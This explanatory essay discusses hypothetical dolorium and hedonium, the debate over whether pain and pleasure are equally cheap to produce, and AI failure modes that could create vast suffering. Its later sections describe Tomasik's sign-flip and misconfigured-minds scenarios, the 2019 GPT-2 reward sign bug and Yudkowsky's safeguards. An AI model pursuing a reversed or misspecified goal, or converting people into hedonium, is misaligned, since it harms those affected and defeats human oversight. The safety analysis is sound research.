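# Dolorium: matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible

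## What dolorium means and where the word came from

Dolorium is hypothetical matter or computing hardware optimized to produce as much suffering as possible from a given quantity of energy or matter. Its opposite is hedonium, also hypothetical, which would produce as much pleasure as possible from the same resources. Philosophers and writers on the long-term future use the two as limiting cases, representing the most suffering and the most pleasure that given resources could yield. Carl Shulman, who writes on artificial intelligence and the far future, used both words in a blog post in March 2012. Hedonium has since appeared in books and journals, but dolorium remains rare.

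"Suffering" in this definition covers any experience that is unpleasant to the one who has it, so dread and despair would count as well as physical pain. Dolorium maximizes the total amount of suffering. Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who published a reply to Shulman's post, points out that hardware optimized for the greatest sum of pleasure need not contain the most intense pleasure, because many milder experiences might add up to more. Dolorium might likewise consist of a few minds in agony or a huge number in moderate misery, depending on which produced more suffering per unit of energy.

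Writers differ over which resource to measure output against. Shulman counted output per joule of energy or per computation. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) instead describes hedonium as the configuration of matter with the most pleasure per kilogram per second. A material that used little energy but a great deal of mass could be the best per joule and still be poor per kilogram.

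### Why anyone would count pleasure per joule

The idea rests on hedonism, one of the three main theories of wellbeing that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it holds many pleasurable experiences and few painful ones. Desire satisfactionists think it depends on whether a person's desires are satisfied, and objective list theorists think it depends on whether the person has certain things that are valuable in themselves. A block of matter that feels bliss and does nothing else is a clear example of something doing very well only under hedonism.

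Classical hedonistic utilitarianism adds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, and that equal amounts count equally wherever they occur. Suppose pleasure is measured in hedons and pain in dolors, units of the same size. Let H be the number of hedons that hedonium yields per joule and D the number of dolors that dolorium yields per joule. Someone with E joules available, and with the hardware already built, can produce at most H × E hedons or D × E dolors. Every other use of the energy gives a net result between these two limits. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and much of that power goes to sight, movement, memory and the upkeep of cells, so even a very happy person is an inefficient source of pleasure by this standard.

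None of this matters to a legislator choosing between tax policies. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) points out that classical utilitarianism began as an ethic for legislators, and that people have treated its calculations as impossible to carry out. But with mature biotechnology, the same ethic may imply a duty to convert the world into matter optimized for raw bliss, and to send self-replicating probes to do the same elsewhere. If the energy of whole galaxies is at stake, small differences in H or D outweigh almost everything else in the sum.

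A classical utilitarian who wants the most pleasure overall does not automatically want every planet turned into perfect hedonium, because building the hardware takes resources. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers self-replicating robots that spread through space making pleasant experiences, where each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last. The robots would produce more welfare by making mediocre experiences and moving on than by perfecting every planet they reached. Over a limited span of time, however, the falling returns to expansion push the best strategy back towards higher quality.

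A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent that has one tries to bring about the outcome with the highest score. The score doesn't have to measure anything good. A standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI system whose score is the number of paperclips in existence. A system could also have a utility function that gives suffering the highest score, and it would then try to make dolorium.

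Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Weak negative utilitarians count both pleasure and pain but give pain more weight than an equal amount of pleasure. Lexical negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, or at least its worst forms. In *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), the interviewer introduces David Pearce, a philosopher who has argued for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, as a self-described lexical negative utilitarian.

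An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than all that has existed on Earth so far. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes such risks as adverse outcomes that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Dolorium in large amounts would be an extreme case, but most s-risks do not involve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also includes suffering that is an unintended consequence of a large project, and suffering from natural processes in which no agent intervenes. Nobody in either case is trying to get the most suffering out of each joule. A gram of dolorium in a laboratory would not be an s-risk unless someone could make much more of it.

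### From utilitronium to dolorium

The name follows a pattern already familiar in online discussions of the far future. "Computronium" is matter organized for the greatest possible computing power, and "utilitronium" extends the idea to matter optimized for utility. LessWrong (2010), a discussion site on rationality and AI, has had a wiki entry on utilitronium since 7 June 2010. The user who created it wrote that the term was hard to find through a search engine but that commenters on the site had mentioned the concept, so the idea is somewhat older than the entry. What counts as utilitronium depends on whose utility is being optimized. For a paperclip maximizer, it is paperclips. An early version of the entry suggested that for a classical utilitarian, it would likely be computronium simulating minds that feel as much pleasure as a mind can. An agent with more complicated values might have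 no utilitronium, because no uniform material would satisfy those values best.

A second word, "orgasmium", was in use by January 2011. On the wiki's old discussion page, preserved by LessWrong, one contributor objected to treating it as a synonym for utilitronium, arguing that utilitronium need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium is matter that itself has the experience. "Hedonium" took on this second meaning, and the site's editors later renamed the orgasmium entry "hedonium". LessWrong defines the substance as having only limited consciousness and being in a constant state of supreme bliss. This definition is looser than Shulman's, because a material could be permanently blissful and still waste most of its energy.

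*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012), published on 24 March, describes hypothetical computing hardware so efficient that it could run emulations of animal nervous systems for far less energy than the animals themselves use. Shulman named such hardware hedonium if it was optimized for pleasure and dolorium, from the Latin *dolor* (pain), if it was optimized for pain. His main question was whether the two would be equally energy-efficient, and his default expectation was that they would. In a passage quoted by Knutsson, Shulman also proposed to distinguish classical utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by the tradeoffs they would make between producing hedonium and producing dolorium.

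Knutsson doubts that the new words help with that task. Philosophers already separate the two positions by asking whether equal quantities of pleasure and pain have equal moral weight. If two people disagree about a tradeoff between hedonium and dolorium, their answers alone would not show whether they disagree about moral weight or only about how much pain a joule of energy can produce. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to define dolorium only by how much suffering it produces and leave open how bad that suffering is.

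The attribution to Shulman comes from the *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its editors credit him with introducing "hedonium", and earlier versions added that he "also defined dolorium". Based on the edit history, that sentence seems to date from May 2021. The version last edited in July 2025 still credits him with hedonium but does not mention dolorium. No earlier use of either word has turned up, so the attribution is probably correct, although such terms can circulate in comment threads before anyone records them, as utilitronium did. The editors also describe hedonium as an arrangement of the universe's resources, which makes it sound like a state of the whole cosmos, but Shulman meant a kind of hardware that could exist in any amount.

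### How hedonium became the better-known word

Bostrom (2014) introduced hedonium to a much wider readership in *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems far more capable than humans. In one passage, he imagines such a system with hedonism as its final goal. It would make computronium and use it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, language or executive function (the capacity to plan and to control one's own behaviour). It might also model that circuitry coarsely, skip the lower-level workings of neurons, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, and have many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut yields more pleasure per unit of resources, provided the minds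 still feel pleasure. In Bostrom's account, the AI decides which shortcuts meet that condition by its own definition of pleasure, so an AI with a faulty definition could fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing.

Later in the book, Bostrom considers what should happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were true and a superintelligence acted on it. Human brains are far from the best way to produce pleasure, so the AI would have a moral reason to turn them into hedonium too. He suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium and humanity keeps a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way.

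The same method would produce dolorium if the AI simulated the circuitry of pain instead of reward, but Bostrom does not say this in the passage. The closest idea in his book appears to be what he calls mind crime. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) summarizes this as the possibility that a superintelligence might contain subroutines capable of suffering. Their suffering would be a side effect of computation done for some other purpose, and nobody would have designed them to suffer efficiently.

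Most later writers have used only the word *hedonium*. Wiktionary labels it rare, and its earliest quotation comes from Bostrom's book, published two years after Shulman's post. The entry also quotes a 2015 article in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza treat the thought of killing ourselves to tile the solar system with hedonium as a reason to reject simple happiness-maximizing. *Hedonium* may be the more common word because people disagree about whether hedonium would be good, and the example is useful to both sides. Hardly anyone thinks dolorium would be good, so it comes up mainly when somebody wants to compare the two. Trammell's 2019 post does this, according to its abstract, and the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis has also used *dolorium* when weighing one against the other.

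Many people associate dolorium with Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering. His essays describe outcomes very like dolorium, but no use of the word has turned up on his website or on that of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which also publishes his work. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that space colonization is more likely to increase total suffering than to decrease it. He began that essay three months before Shulman's post and revised it for years afterwards. He has also written about near misses, in which an attempt to give an AI system human values almost succeeds, but a remaining error, such as a reversed sign, causes harm.

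### What would have to be true for dolorium to be possible

Dolorium is possible only if some physical arrangements suffer and people or machines could build them on purpose. Animals meet the first condition. The second is less certain, but it doesn't require conscious computers. If only living tissue can suffer, the most efficient dolorium would be some kind of tissue, and D would probably be lower than with the ultra-efficient hardware Shulman describes. Dolorium also doesn't require physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states. The EA Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* puts the share of physicalists among philosophers of mind at 55% and adds that many of the others think mind and matter are closely linked. If an arrangement of matter reliably comes with suffering, an engineer could use it without knowing why.

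The savings that Bostrom describes also depend on being able to produce suffering without most of the rest of an animal's mind. Otherwise, the best available dolorium might be little more efficient than a suffering animal. There is some evidence that the parts of a painful experience can occur separately. A post on Tomasik's blog, *Pain vs. suffering and animals vs. humans* (2012), cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. The condition shows that pain and suffering are distinct, so a machine that copied only the sensory side of pain would not be dolorium. It is weaker evidence that suffering can occur without most of a mind, because these patients have whole minds and lack the suffering.

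Some accounts of suffering make that separation look doubtful. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *Prolonged Pain leads to Cascades*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, that severe and lasting pain sets off a cascade of mental changes that suppresses a person's other plans and interests until most of the mind is occupied with getting rid of the pain. If suffering is this disruption, a circuit with no other plans cannot suffer. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for a related view, that suffering is a negative state which the sufferer would avoid given any choice and cannot simply wish away. On that view, dolorium would need at least something that wants the state to end. Neither account rules dolorium out, because a designer could include a few goals for the pain to frustrate, or a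 bare desire for relief, and leave out language and long-term memory. Each addition uses energy, though, so these accounts imply a lower D than if pain circuitry alone could suffer.

One doubt about hedonium doesn't apply to dolorium. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If these views are correct, there is no pleasure beyond contentment for hedonium to maximize, while suffering can still get worse.

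Very little is known about how to build hedonium or dolorium. An EA Forum post on hedonium describes it as a mind pared down to the essentials of happy experience and made as cheaply as possible. The post's title addresses illusionists, who hold that consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it is an illusion. Its author is about 75% confident that some version of an attempt to build hedonium would be worthwhile, but says nobody has built it, tried to, or even set out a plan for trying. Dolorium is presumably no further along, since building it would require the same missing knowledge of which processes make an experience feel good or bad.

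It would also be hard to tell whether one had built dolorium. In his essay on whether happiness and suffering are symmetric, on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik observes that it is unclear when a stimulus counts as positive or negative for simple reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour in response to numerical rewards. Complex, human-like minds are easier to judge. If a signal has the same kind of effects in a brain as eating chocolate, only stronger, an observer has grounds for calling it a more positive experience. Efficient designs of the sort Bostrom describes would lack most of these points of comparison. An engineer who stripped a mind down to a single circuit might be unable to tell whether the result was hedonium, dolorium, or a device that felt nothing.

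## Would pain be as cheap to produce as pleasure?

Shulman asked whether a joule of energy would produce as much pain in dolorium as pleasure in hedonium. He used H for the pleasure hedonium produces per joule and D for the pain dolorium produces per joule. In a line that Knutsson quotes, he wrote that "by symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D".

The default expectation that pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce could mean that we have no reason to guess which takes more, or it could mean that they probably take the same amount. Ignorance would justify only the first claim. Someone who knows nothing about two mountains has no reason to bet on either being taller, but would still be surprised if they were the same height. There would have to be some reason for H and D to be equal, and the obvious candidate is that pain is the same process as pleasure with its sign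 reversed. An engineer could then turn any efficient design for one into an equally efficient design for the other.

### Why pain tends to be stronger in animals

Human experience seems to count against H = D. Few people would accept an hour of torture in exchange for an hour of any pleasure they know. Shulman offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal that dies of an injury loses all the offspring it might still have had, while a single mating offers only a chance of one pregnancy. Suppose an animal can expect ten more offspring and each mating adds a fifth of an offspring on average. Avoiding death then preserves fifty times as many expected offspring as one mating adds. Natural selection would favour animals that feel the pain of a deadly injury far more strongly than the pleasure of mating.

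Someone designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy this imbalance. Shulman wrote that "there is nothing problematic about the idea of much more intense pleasures" (quoted by Magnus Vinding in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*). Shulman and Bostrom later made the more general point, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), that biological minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. Animals are therefore a poor sample for estimating what the best hardware could do.

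Vinding considers whether the evolutionary premise is true. An animal that wins great power might have so many offspring that it gains more, relative to an average animal, than an average animal would lose by dying. He doesn't find this wholly convincing, because having many offspring takes continual effort, whereas death ends all chance of reproducing at once. He has more sympathy for the idea that animals look for mates to relieve a craving. If so, mating brings them back towards contentment but never above it. Evolution would then have made some cravings stronger than others, and comparing injury with sex would reveal little about pleasure as a positive state.

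Even if Shulman's account is right, it supports H = D only indirectly, by removing a piece of evidence against it. Evolution would have made pain stronger than pleasure in animals whether D was equal to H, twice H or half of H. Vinding adds that intense suffering might remain useful to future beings if they have to compete as animals did. That is a reason to expect a good deal of suffering in a competitive future, but it doesn't affect H or D, which depend only on which minds are possible, not on which will exist.

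### Is pain just pleasure with the sign reversed?

Tomasik gives moral priority to reducing suffering, but he thinks the processes behind pain and pleasure look fairly symmetric in principle. He compares their components. Sensory receptors send the brain an alarm or a pleasant signal, and neural networks combine this with other information to judge the situation bad or good. The animal then learns to repeat what it did less or more often, forms traumatic or joyful memories, and tries to escape or to continue. A human also thinks "this is awful" or "this is wonderful" and plans accordingly. Minsky drew up similar lists in *The Emotion Machine* and concluded that pain and pleasure use some of the same machinery, since both narrow attention and push other goals aside.

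Some components of suffering, such as stress hormones and a racing heart, are not the opposite of what the body does in pleasure. Tomasik doubts that these bodily changes make up most of what is bad about suffering, and an engineer could presumably leave them out anyway. The impulses to escape pain and pursue pleasure are harder to dismiss. They might be the same impulse pointed in opposite directions ("make it stop", "make it continue") or two different kinds of impulse. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. If that holds for every possible mind, an efficient design for pleasure would not guarantee an equally efficient one for pain, and H and D could be equal only by coincidence. But Shriver's evidence comes from animal brains,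 and the evolutionary argument is a reason not to generalize from those.

Tomasik also describes a much simpler mind, a reinforcement-learning agent whose rewards are numbers between 0 and 1. Nothing in the agent marks any particular reward as neutral. If 0.5 counts as neutral, then 0.7 is a pleasure of 0.2 and 0.3 is a pain of the same size, and an agent that doesn't discount the future would be equally willing to take one of each or two neutral experiences. Setting the neutral point at 1 instead would turn every lower reward into suffering without changing the agent's behavior.

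The choice of zero determines whether H equals D. For example, suppose that each moment of the agent's experience uses one joule whatever the reward, and that no other hardware is more efficient. Hedonium would keep the agent's reward at 1, and dolorium would keep it at 0.

| Reward counted as neutral | H (hedons per joule) | D (dolors per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
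| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The hardware and energy are the same in every row. H equals D only when the neutral point is halfway between the best and worst states.

For a human-like mind, the zero point might be less arbitrary. One could set it at an experience the mind would be equally willing to have or to replace with the same length of unconsciousness. This test requires a mind that understands the choice, which the stripped-down circuits of the most efficient designs would not. Even where the test works, it might not put the zero point halfway along the scale.

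On Epicurean views, which allow no pleasure beyond contentment, the zero point is at the top of the scale. H would be zero, while D would be above zero because suffering plainly exists. If correct, this objection would show Shulman's equation to be false, which the other objections would not. The evidence for it is mostly introspective. Vinding cites his own experience and that of Roger Thisdell, a meditator who has experienced many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as something positive. Many other people would say their best moments were better than merely being undisturbed, and it is hard to see how either side could prove the other wrong.

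Vinding objects more generally that Shulman never justified the words "by symmetry". This leaves H = D unsupported, but doesn't make it less likely than any particular alternative. Tomasik's comparison gives it some support, because it's a reason to think that much of the same machinery could produce either pleasure or pain. However, the comparison can't establish where the zero point between them lies.

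### What would count as one unit

Knutsson's main objection is that pleasure and pain may not come in amounts that anyone could add, subtract or compare, a doubt that better instruments wouldn't resolve. To illustrate this, he asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. If a unit of fear is called a fearon and a unit of pride a pridon, nobody could work out whether a joule yields more fearons or more pridons, because nobody has said how much fear makes one fearon. He thinks hedons and dolors are in much the same position, although he doesn't insist that the analogy is exact.

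Some philosophers propose measuring pleasure and pain in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that the subject can detect. Experimenters could perhaps ask people to report such changes, but it is less clear what would count as one for a fish, and even less clear for hardware that nobody has built. Knutsson also points out that designing a machine to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might seem like cheating. If a device could distinguish a thousand grades of a faint itch, and a person could distinguish only fifty grades of pain between comfort and agony, the itch at its worst would count as twenty times as bad as the agony.

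Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* offers a more promising answer, called dimensionalism. It treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, as hot and cold are opposite sides of temperature. If Moen is right, it makes sense to speak of equal amounts of pleasure and pain, and Knutsson's analogy with fear and pride is misleading because those two emotions don't share a dimension. We would still need to find the neutral point and measure how much energy a step in either direction takes.

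Shulman was aware that measurement involves definitions and value judgements. He thought the symmetry would hold if one relied on data such as agents' choices and the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. Knutsson replies that a researcher must already know which pains and pleasures are equal in amount before checking whether they take the same number of neurons.

Choices seem more useful because they give a rough exchange rate between existing pains and pleasures. People take painful jobs for money, and mice will cross an electrified floor for better food. Knutsson wishes Shulman had explained how such behaviour bears on hardware that doesn't exist yet. That inference is hard to make because a designed mind might willingly trade a minute of its worst state for a minute of its best, but its designer could equally have made it demand ten minutes. Tomasik makes a similar point about reports.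 A computer can print that an experience was worth being tortured for, but the sentence is evidence only if it reflects what happened inside the computer. If researchers have to examine the inner process to decide whether to trust a choice or a report, they still need a way to measure that process.

If pleasure and pain have no common unit, H = D is meaningless, and so is the claim that pain takes fewer resources to produce. If they have a common unit that nobody has identified yet, H = D is meaningful but unsupported. Knutsson leaves both possibilities open. He adds that whether H equals D may depend on how pleasure and pain are defined, and that a definition that makes H equal D may not be the one that matters morally.

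### The cheapest pain may be mild

H and D measure totals per joule, so, as Knutsson notes, a person could accept that H equals D and still believe that the worst possible pain is far more intense than the best possible pleasure. The most efficient design for pain might even consist of mild experiences while the most efficient design for pleasure did not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that running a mind for an hour takes 25 units of energy if it suffers at intensity 10 and 1 unit if it suffers at intensity 1. Let one dolor be an hour of suffering at intensity 1. Then 100 units of energy could run four of the intense minds for an hour, producing 40 dolors, or a hundred of the mild ones, producing 100. The more efficient dolorium in this case is a large population with something like a persistent headache, rather than a small one in agony.

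The result depends on costs being convex, meaning that they rise faster than intensity. Trammell's case for mediocre experiences rests on the same assumption. It is unknown whether the costs of running minds are convex. If a mind ten times as intense cost only five times as much to run, agony would produce more suffering than milder pain for the same cost.

Even a mild pain also needs enough machinery for somebody to feel it, and running that machinery takes a fixed amount of energy. Suppose that a mind in pain of intensity *q* uses *F* + *q*² units of energy, where *F* is the fixed amount. It then produces *q* / (*F* + *q*²) dolors per unit of energy, which is highest when *q* equals the square root of *F*. If *F* is 1, the best intensity is 1 and each unit of energy produces half a dolor. If *F* is 100, the best intensity is 10 and each unit produces a twentieth of a dolor. The more machinery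 a mind needs, the more intense the pain in the best dolorium and the less suffering it produces from the same amount of energy.

Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, gives a reason to think that this fixed resource requirement is large. He considers a deliberately naive design for hedonium, a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would become a design for dolorium. Since a change in the dictionary can't turn happiness into suffering, Armstrong concludes that the program was never happy, because its symbols refer to nothing.

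He thinks real happiness needs symbols tied to a world, so that an outside analyst could work out what they meant even if every label were scrambled. To have a happy memory, a program must actually store and retrieve memories. To expect something, it must be able to be surprised, which is a problem if trillions of identical copies run the same script. A design with all these features looks more like a population of complex, varied agents who happen to be very happy than a uniform material.

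The same reasoning applies to dolorium, because a program doesn't suffer merely by repeating "I am in agony." However, Armstrong may be asking for too much. What a symbol means and what an experience feels like could be separate matters, and an animal with few concepts can apparently be in severe pain. His argument is most convincing against designs that consist of little more than labels. In those designs, hedonium and dolorium differ by one word and are perfectly symmetrical because neither feels anything. If feelings depend on a working mind, both H and D fall, but not necessarily by the same amount. For instance, pain might require a goal to frustrate while pleasure requires none, which would make D lower than H.

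### The cost of finding a design

Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to develop the hardware and its software. Knutsson observes that dolorium could take fewer resources to create than hedonium, or be easier to create, even if the finished products were equally efficient. On present evidence, that seems quite likely for anyone who starts from an existing brain, because torture has never required neuroscience and everyone who has tried to produce lasting bliss has failed.

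In *Hedonic asymmetries*, Christiano (2020) explains the difference by comparing evolution to an engineer who trains an agent with rewards and penalties. If the engineer mistakenly penalizes something harmless, the agent avoids it and usually loses little. If the engineer mistakenly rewards something useless, the agent keeps seeking it out and neglects everything else. Natural selection has therefore worked against every easy route to pleasure that animals found, and boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasures may be among the results. Routes to extreme pain faced no comparable selection pressure, because animals don't seek them out. A reader commenting on the post adds that if strong pain and extreme pain lead to the same avoidance, selection does not favor the weaker one.

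Christiano is fairly hopeful about this. The defences only had to be good enough to stop our ancestors, and he thinks they probably don't make it impossible to create outcomes as good as the worst ones are bad. Someone building a mind from scratch could leave the defences out.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *A review of what affective neuroscience knows* conjectures that among randomly assembled conscious systems, unpleasant states would outnumber pleasant ones, just as there are more ways to break a thing than to make it. This is a guess, since no one can sample such systems. If it is correct, someone searching blindly would find dolorium sooner than hedonium, even without starting from an evolved brain.

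The search for a design matters less the larger the project is. Suppose that developing dolorium takes a million joules and developing hedonium takes a billion, and that each then yields one unit per joule. With two billion joules, a builder could produce almost twice as many dolors as hedons. With the output of a star, the difference would be too small to notice, because each design has to be developed only once and can then be copied indefinitely. A difference in the energy needed for development could therefore determine which of the two a small group managed to make, but it would have almost no effect on how much a civilization could produce once it had both designs.

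## How dolorium might come to exist: reversed goals, threats and malice

Someone might make dolorium deliberately, to threaten or punish others, or an AI system might make it because of a mistake in its goal, even if nobody intended harm. Tomasik's essay on near misses, published on his website Reducing Suffering, describes how such a mistake could happen.

### A perfect goal with the wrong sign

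In a scenario he calls SignFlip, Tomasik assumes for the example that humanity has a single, coherent utility function, V, and that an extremely capable AI system contains a perfect representation of it. People tell the system to maximize V, but an error reverses the sign and it maximizes -V. A cosmic ray striking the computer's memory or a programmer leaving out a minus sign could cause this. The system would then spread to all the galaxies within reach and fill them with torment, death and whatever else people consider evil.

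The more accurate V is, the worse the result of reversing it. A paperclip maximizer with its sign reversed would only prevent paperclips, and most possible futures contain hardly any. But V ranks every outcome people care about, so a system that can use it to find the best future can also use it to find the worst. If V gave no weight to insects, the reversed system would have no reason to torment them. If someone had persuaded humanity to care about insects, and V reflected this, the reversed system would create astronomical numbers of suffering ants and cockroaches.

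SignFlip produces dolorium only for some versions of V. Most people also care about things like justice and knowledge, so the worst future by their standards would spend some resources on destroying those. Many people think no number of headaches is as bad as torture, and reversing their values would produce agony even if mild pain gave more suffering per joule. Dolorium results when V counts nothing except the total amount of pain, or of pleasure and pain. Tomasik compares three goals of this simpler kind.

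| Goal given to the system | If it works | If the sign is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism: most pleasure minus pain | Hedonium | Dolorium |
| Negative utilitarianism: least suffering | No suffering | Dolorium |
| "Positive utilitarianism": most pleasure, ignoring pain | Hedonium | No pleasure |

He jokes that the last row may be the only good argument for positive utilitarianism.

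His other scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, is slightly more realistic. People ask the system to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its specification of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The density of suffering is vastly lower than in SignFlip because the system isn't trying to cause suffering efficiently. The total could still be enormous, especially if each mind took few resources to run. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if resource use depended only on neurons, the system could run 28 cows in place of one human. Someone who values a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human would think a universe of miserable cows worse than one of miserable people. Negative utilitarianism is the safest of the three goals here, because a system with that goal wouldn't try to create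 happy minds.

### Why the risk could rise before it falls

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Without it, Tomasik argues, AI development would probably produce something like a paperclip maximizer, whose goals are too far from human values to be a near miss. Perfect research would leave no error. The risk of a near miss is highest somewhere in between, just as tax revenue on the Laffer curve is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks between them.

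As a rough illustration, suppose developers have the same chance of aiming a system at human values as they do of then getting every detail right, and that the two are independent. If both chances are 10%, the chance of a near miss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. It rises to 25% when both are 50% and falls back to 9% when both are 90%.

More alignment research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak the world is on. Tomasik suggests that people worried about near misses should work on preventing them specifically, which he considers more effective than changing the total amount of alignment research. He also points out that the curve leaves out every other source of suffering. The system in MisconfiguredMinds might at least understand that it should avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer might simulate people in unbearable pain if that helped it make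 paperclips.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses a calculation to argue that giving an AI system a concern for suffering could do more harm than good. Let *f* be the suffering in the default future, as a fraction of the maximum possible, and let *p* be the probability that a sign flip makes the system maximize suffering instead of reducing it. If the concern works as intended, it removes at most *f*. If the sign flips, suffering rises from *f* to the maximum, an increase of 1 − *f*. The expected benefit is therefore at most (1 − *p*)*f* − *p*(1 − *f*) = *f* − *p*, so the concern does harm on average whenever *p* is greater than *f*.

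Tomasik guesses that *f* might be one in a million. There is far less suffering than there could be, so there is far more room to increase it than to reduce it. The calculation applies to a system whose goal would not otherwise include reducing suffering. A system with a classical utilitarian goal would already make dolorium if the sign of that goal flipped, so adding the reduction of suffering to its goal could hardly make that outcome worse.

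He calls the calculation simplistic and SignFlip a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could catch human errors by each specifying the utility function and comparing results. He is undecided on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects it is quite beneficial among people who can study problems like this one, but he is less sure about trying to write it explicitly into an AI system.

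### OpenAI's sign error

In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the goal of GPT-2, an early language model, while training it to continue text in a positive tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports the error. Human labelers chose the best of four sample continuations. This sort of task required about 5,000 samples, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained GPT-2 to score well on it. A "KL penalty" lowered the score if GPT-2's text moved too far from what the original model would have written, which kept the text in natural language.

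If *r* is the reward and *K* the penalty, the intended score was *r* − *K*. Reversing the whole score would give −*r* + *K*, and training would then favor gibberish. But the bug, which the researchers introduced while reorganizing their code, also reversed the sign of *K* a second time. This left −*r* − *K*, so GPT-2 learned to write fluent text that the labelers would hate. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler stop the process.

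The error resembles SignFlip because the rest of the system worked. Clear instructions to the labelers gave the reversed training a definite target, and the penalty kept the text readable. Tomasik gives a human example from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide who was asked about a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the chairman's account, whereas a correct or meaningless reply would have been harmless.

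In a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, participants debated what the GPT-2 bug implied for more powerful systems. One lowered their estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from around 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the objections. Another, who reported making sign errors many times, said that a system starting with no knowledge would most likely fail to learn. They put the chance of such a system killing everyone before anybody noticed a problem at under one in a million, and said they would have gone lower if they didn't distrust very small probabilities. Dolorium would be even less likely, since a system could kill everyone without creating more suffering.

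GPT-2, however, could already write fluent English when the researchers reversed its goal. Developers of today's language models also train general abilities first, so a reversed goal would not necessarily make a system useless. Other people on LessWrong worried about errors after release. For example, a programmer might change the meaning of a database setting, and a system that was still learning would start pursuing the opposite of its target after passing all its tests. The more convincing reply is that developers would notice, because a system that does the opposite of its job is much easier to spot than one with a subtle flaw. This holds only if somebody is watching and can still switch the system off.

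The result of Tomasik's calculation depends heavily on the probability of a flip. At 1 in 30,000, the expected loss is about 33 times the largest possible gain, but at 1 in a billion it is a thousandth of that gain. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle which figure was closer. The value of *f* is just as uncertain, and it depends partly on how efficient dolorium could be. If the worst possible future contained a hundred times less suffering than Tomasik's guess implies, *f* would be 1 in 10,000, and even a 1 in 30,000 chance of a flip would be worth taking.

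### Keeping a system far from the worst outcomes

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as an outcome worse than an AI system quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A system that maximizes a quantity V is only a small change away from one that maximizes -V, so Yudkowsky proposes choosing designs from which no simple error leads to an outcome that bad, rather than relying only on preventing sign errors.

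Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy, W, so that the utility function becomes V + W. W assigns its lowest value to a piece of paper carrying a particular meaningless string of characters. If the sign of the whole function flipped, the system would cover the universe in these pieces of paper instead of bringing about what people fear most. But a system working properly would recognize that nobody would create such papers if W didn't exist, and it would leave W out of any successor it built. He suggests fixing this by choosing an event that nobody minds but that would happen occasionally anyway. Even then, the decoy would be useless if the error reversed only V.

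He prefers to give early systems limited tasks and never a full representation of human values, particularly of what is worse than death. Such a system would avoid any major effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, the people labeling them would give death and every fate worse than death the same "bad" label. Reversing the system's goal might still lead to extinction, but it wouldn't make the system aim specifically for torture.

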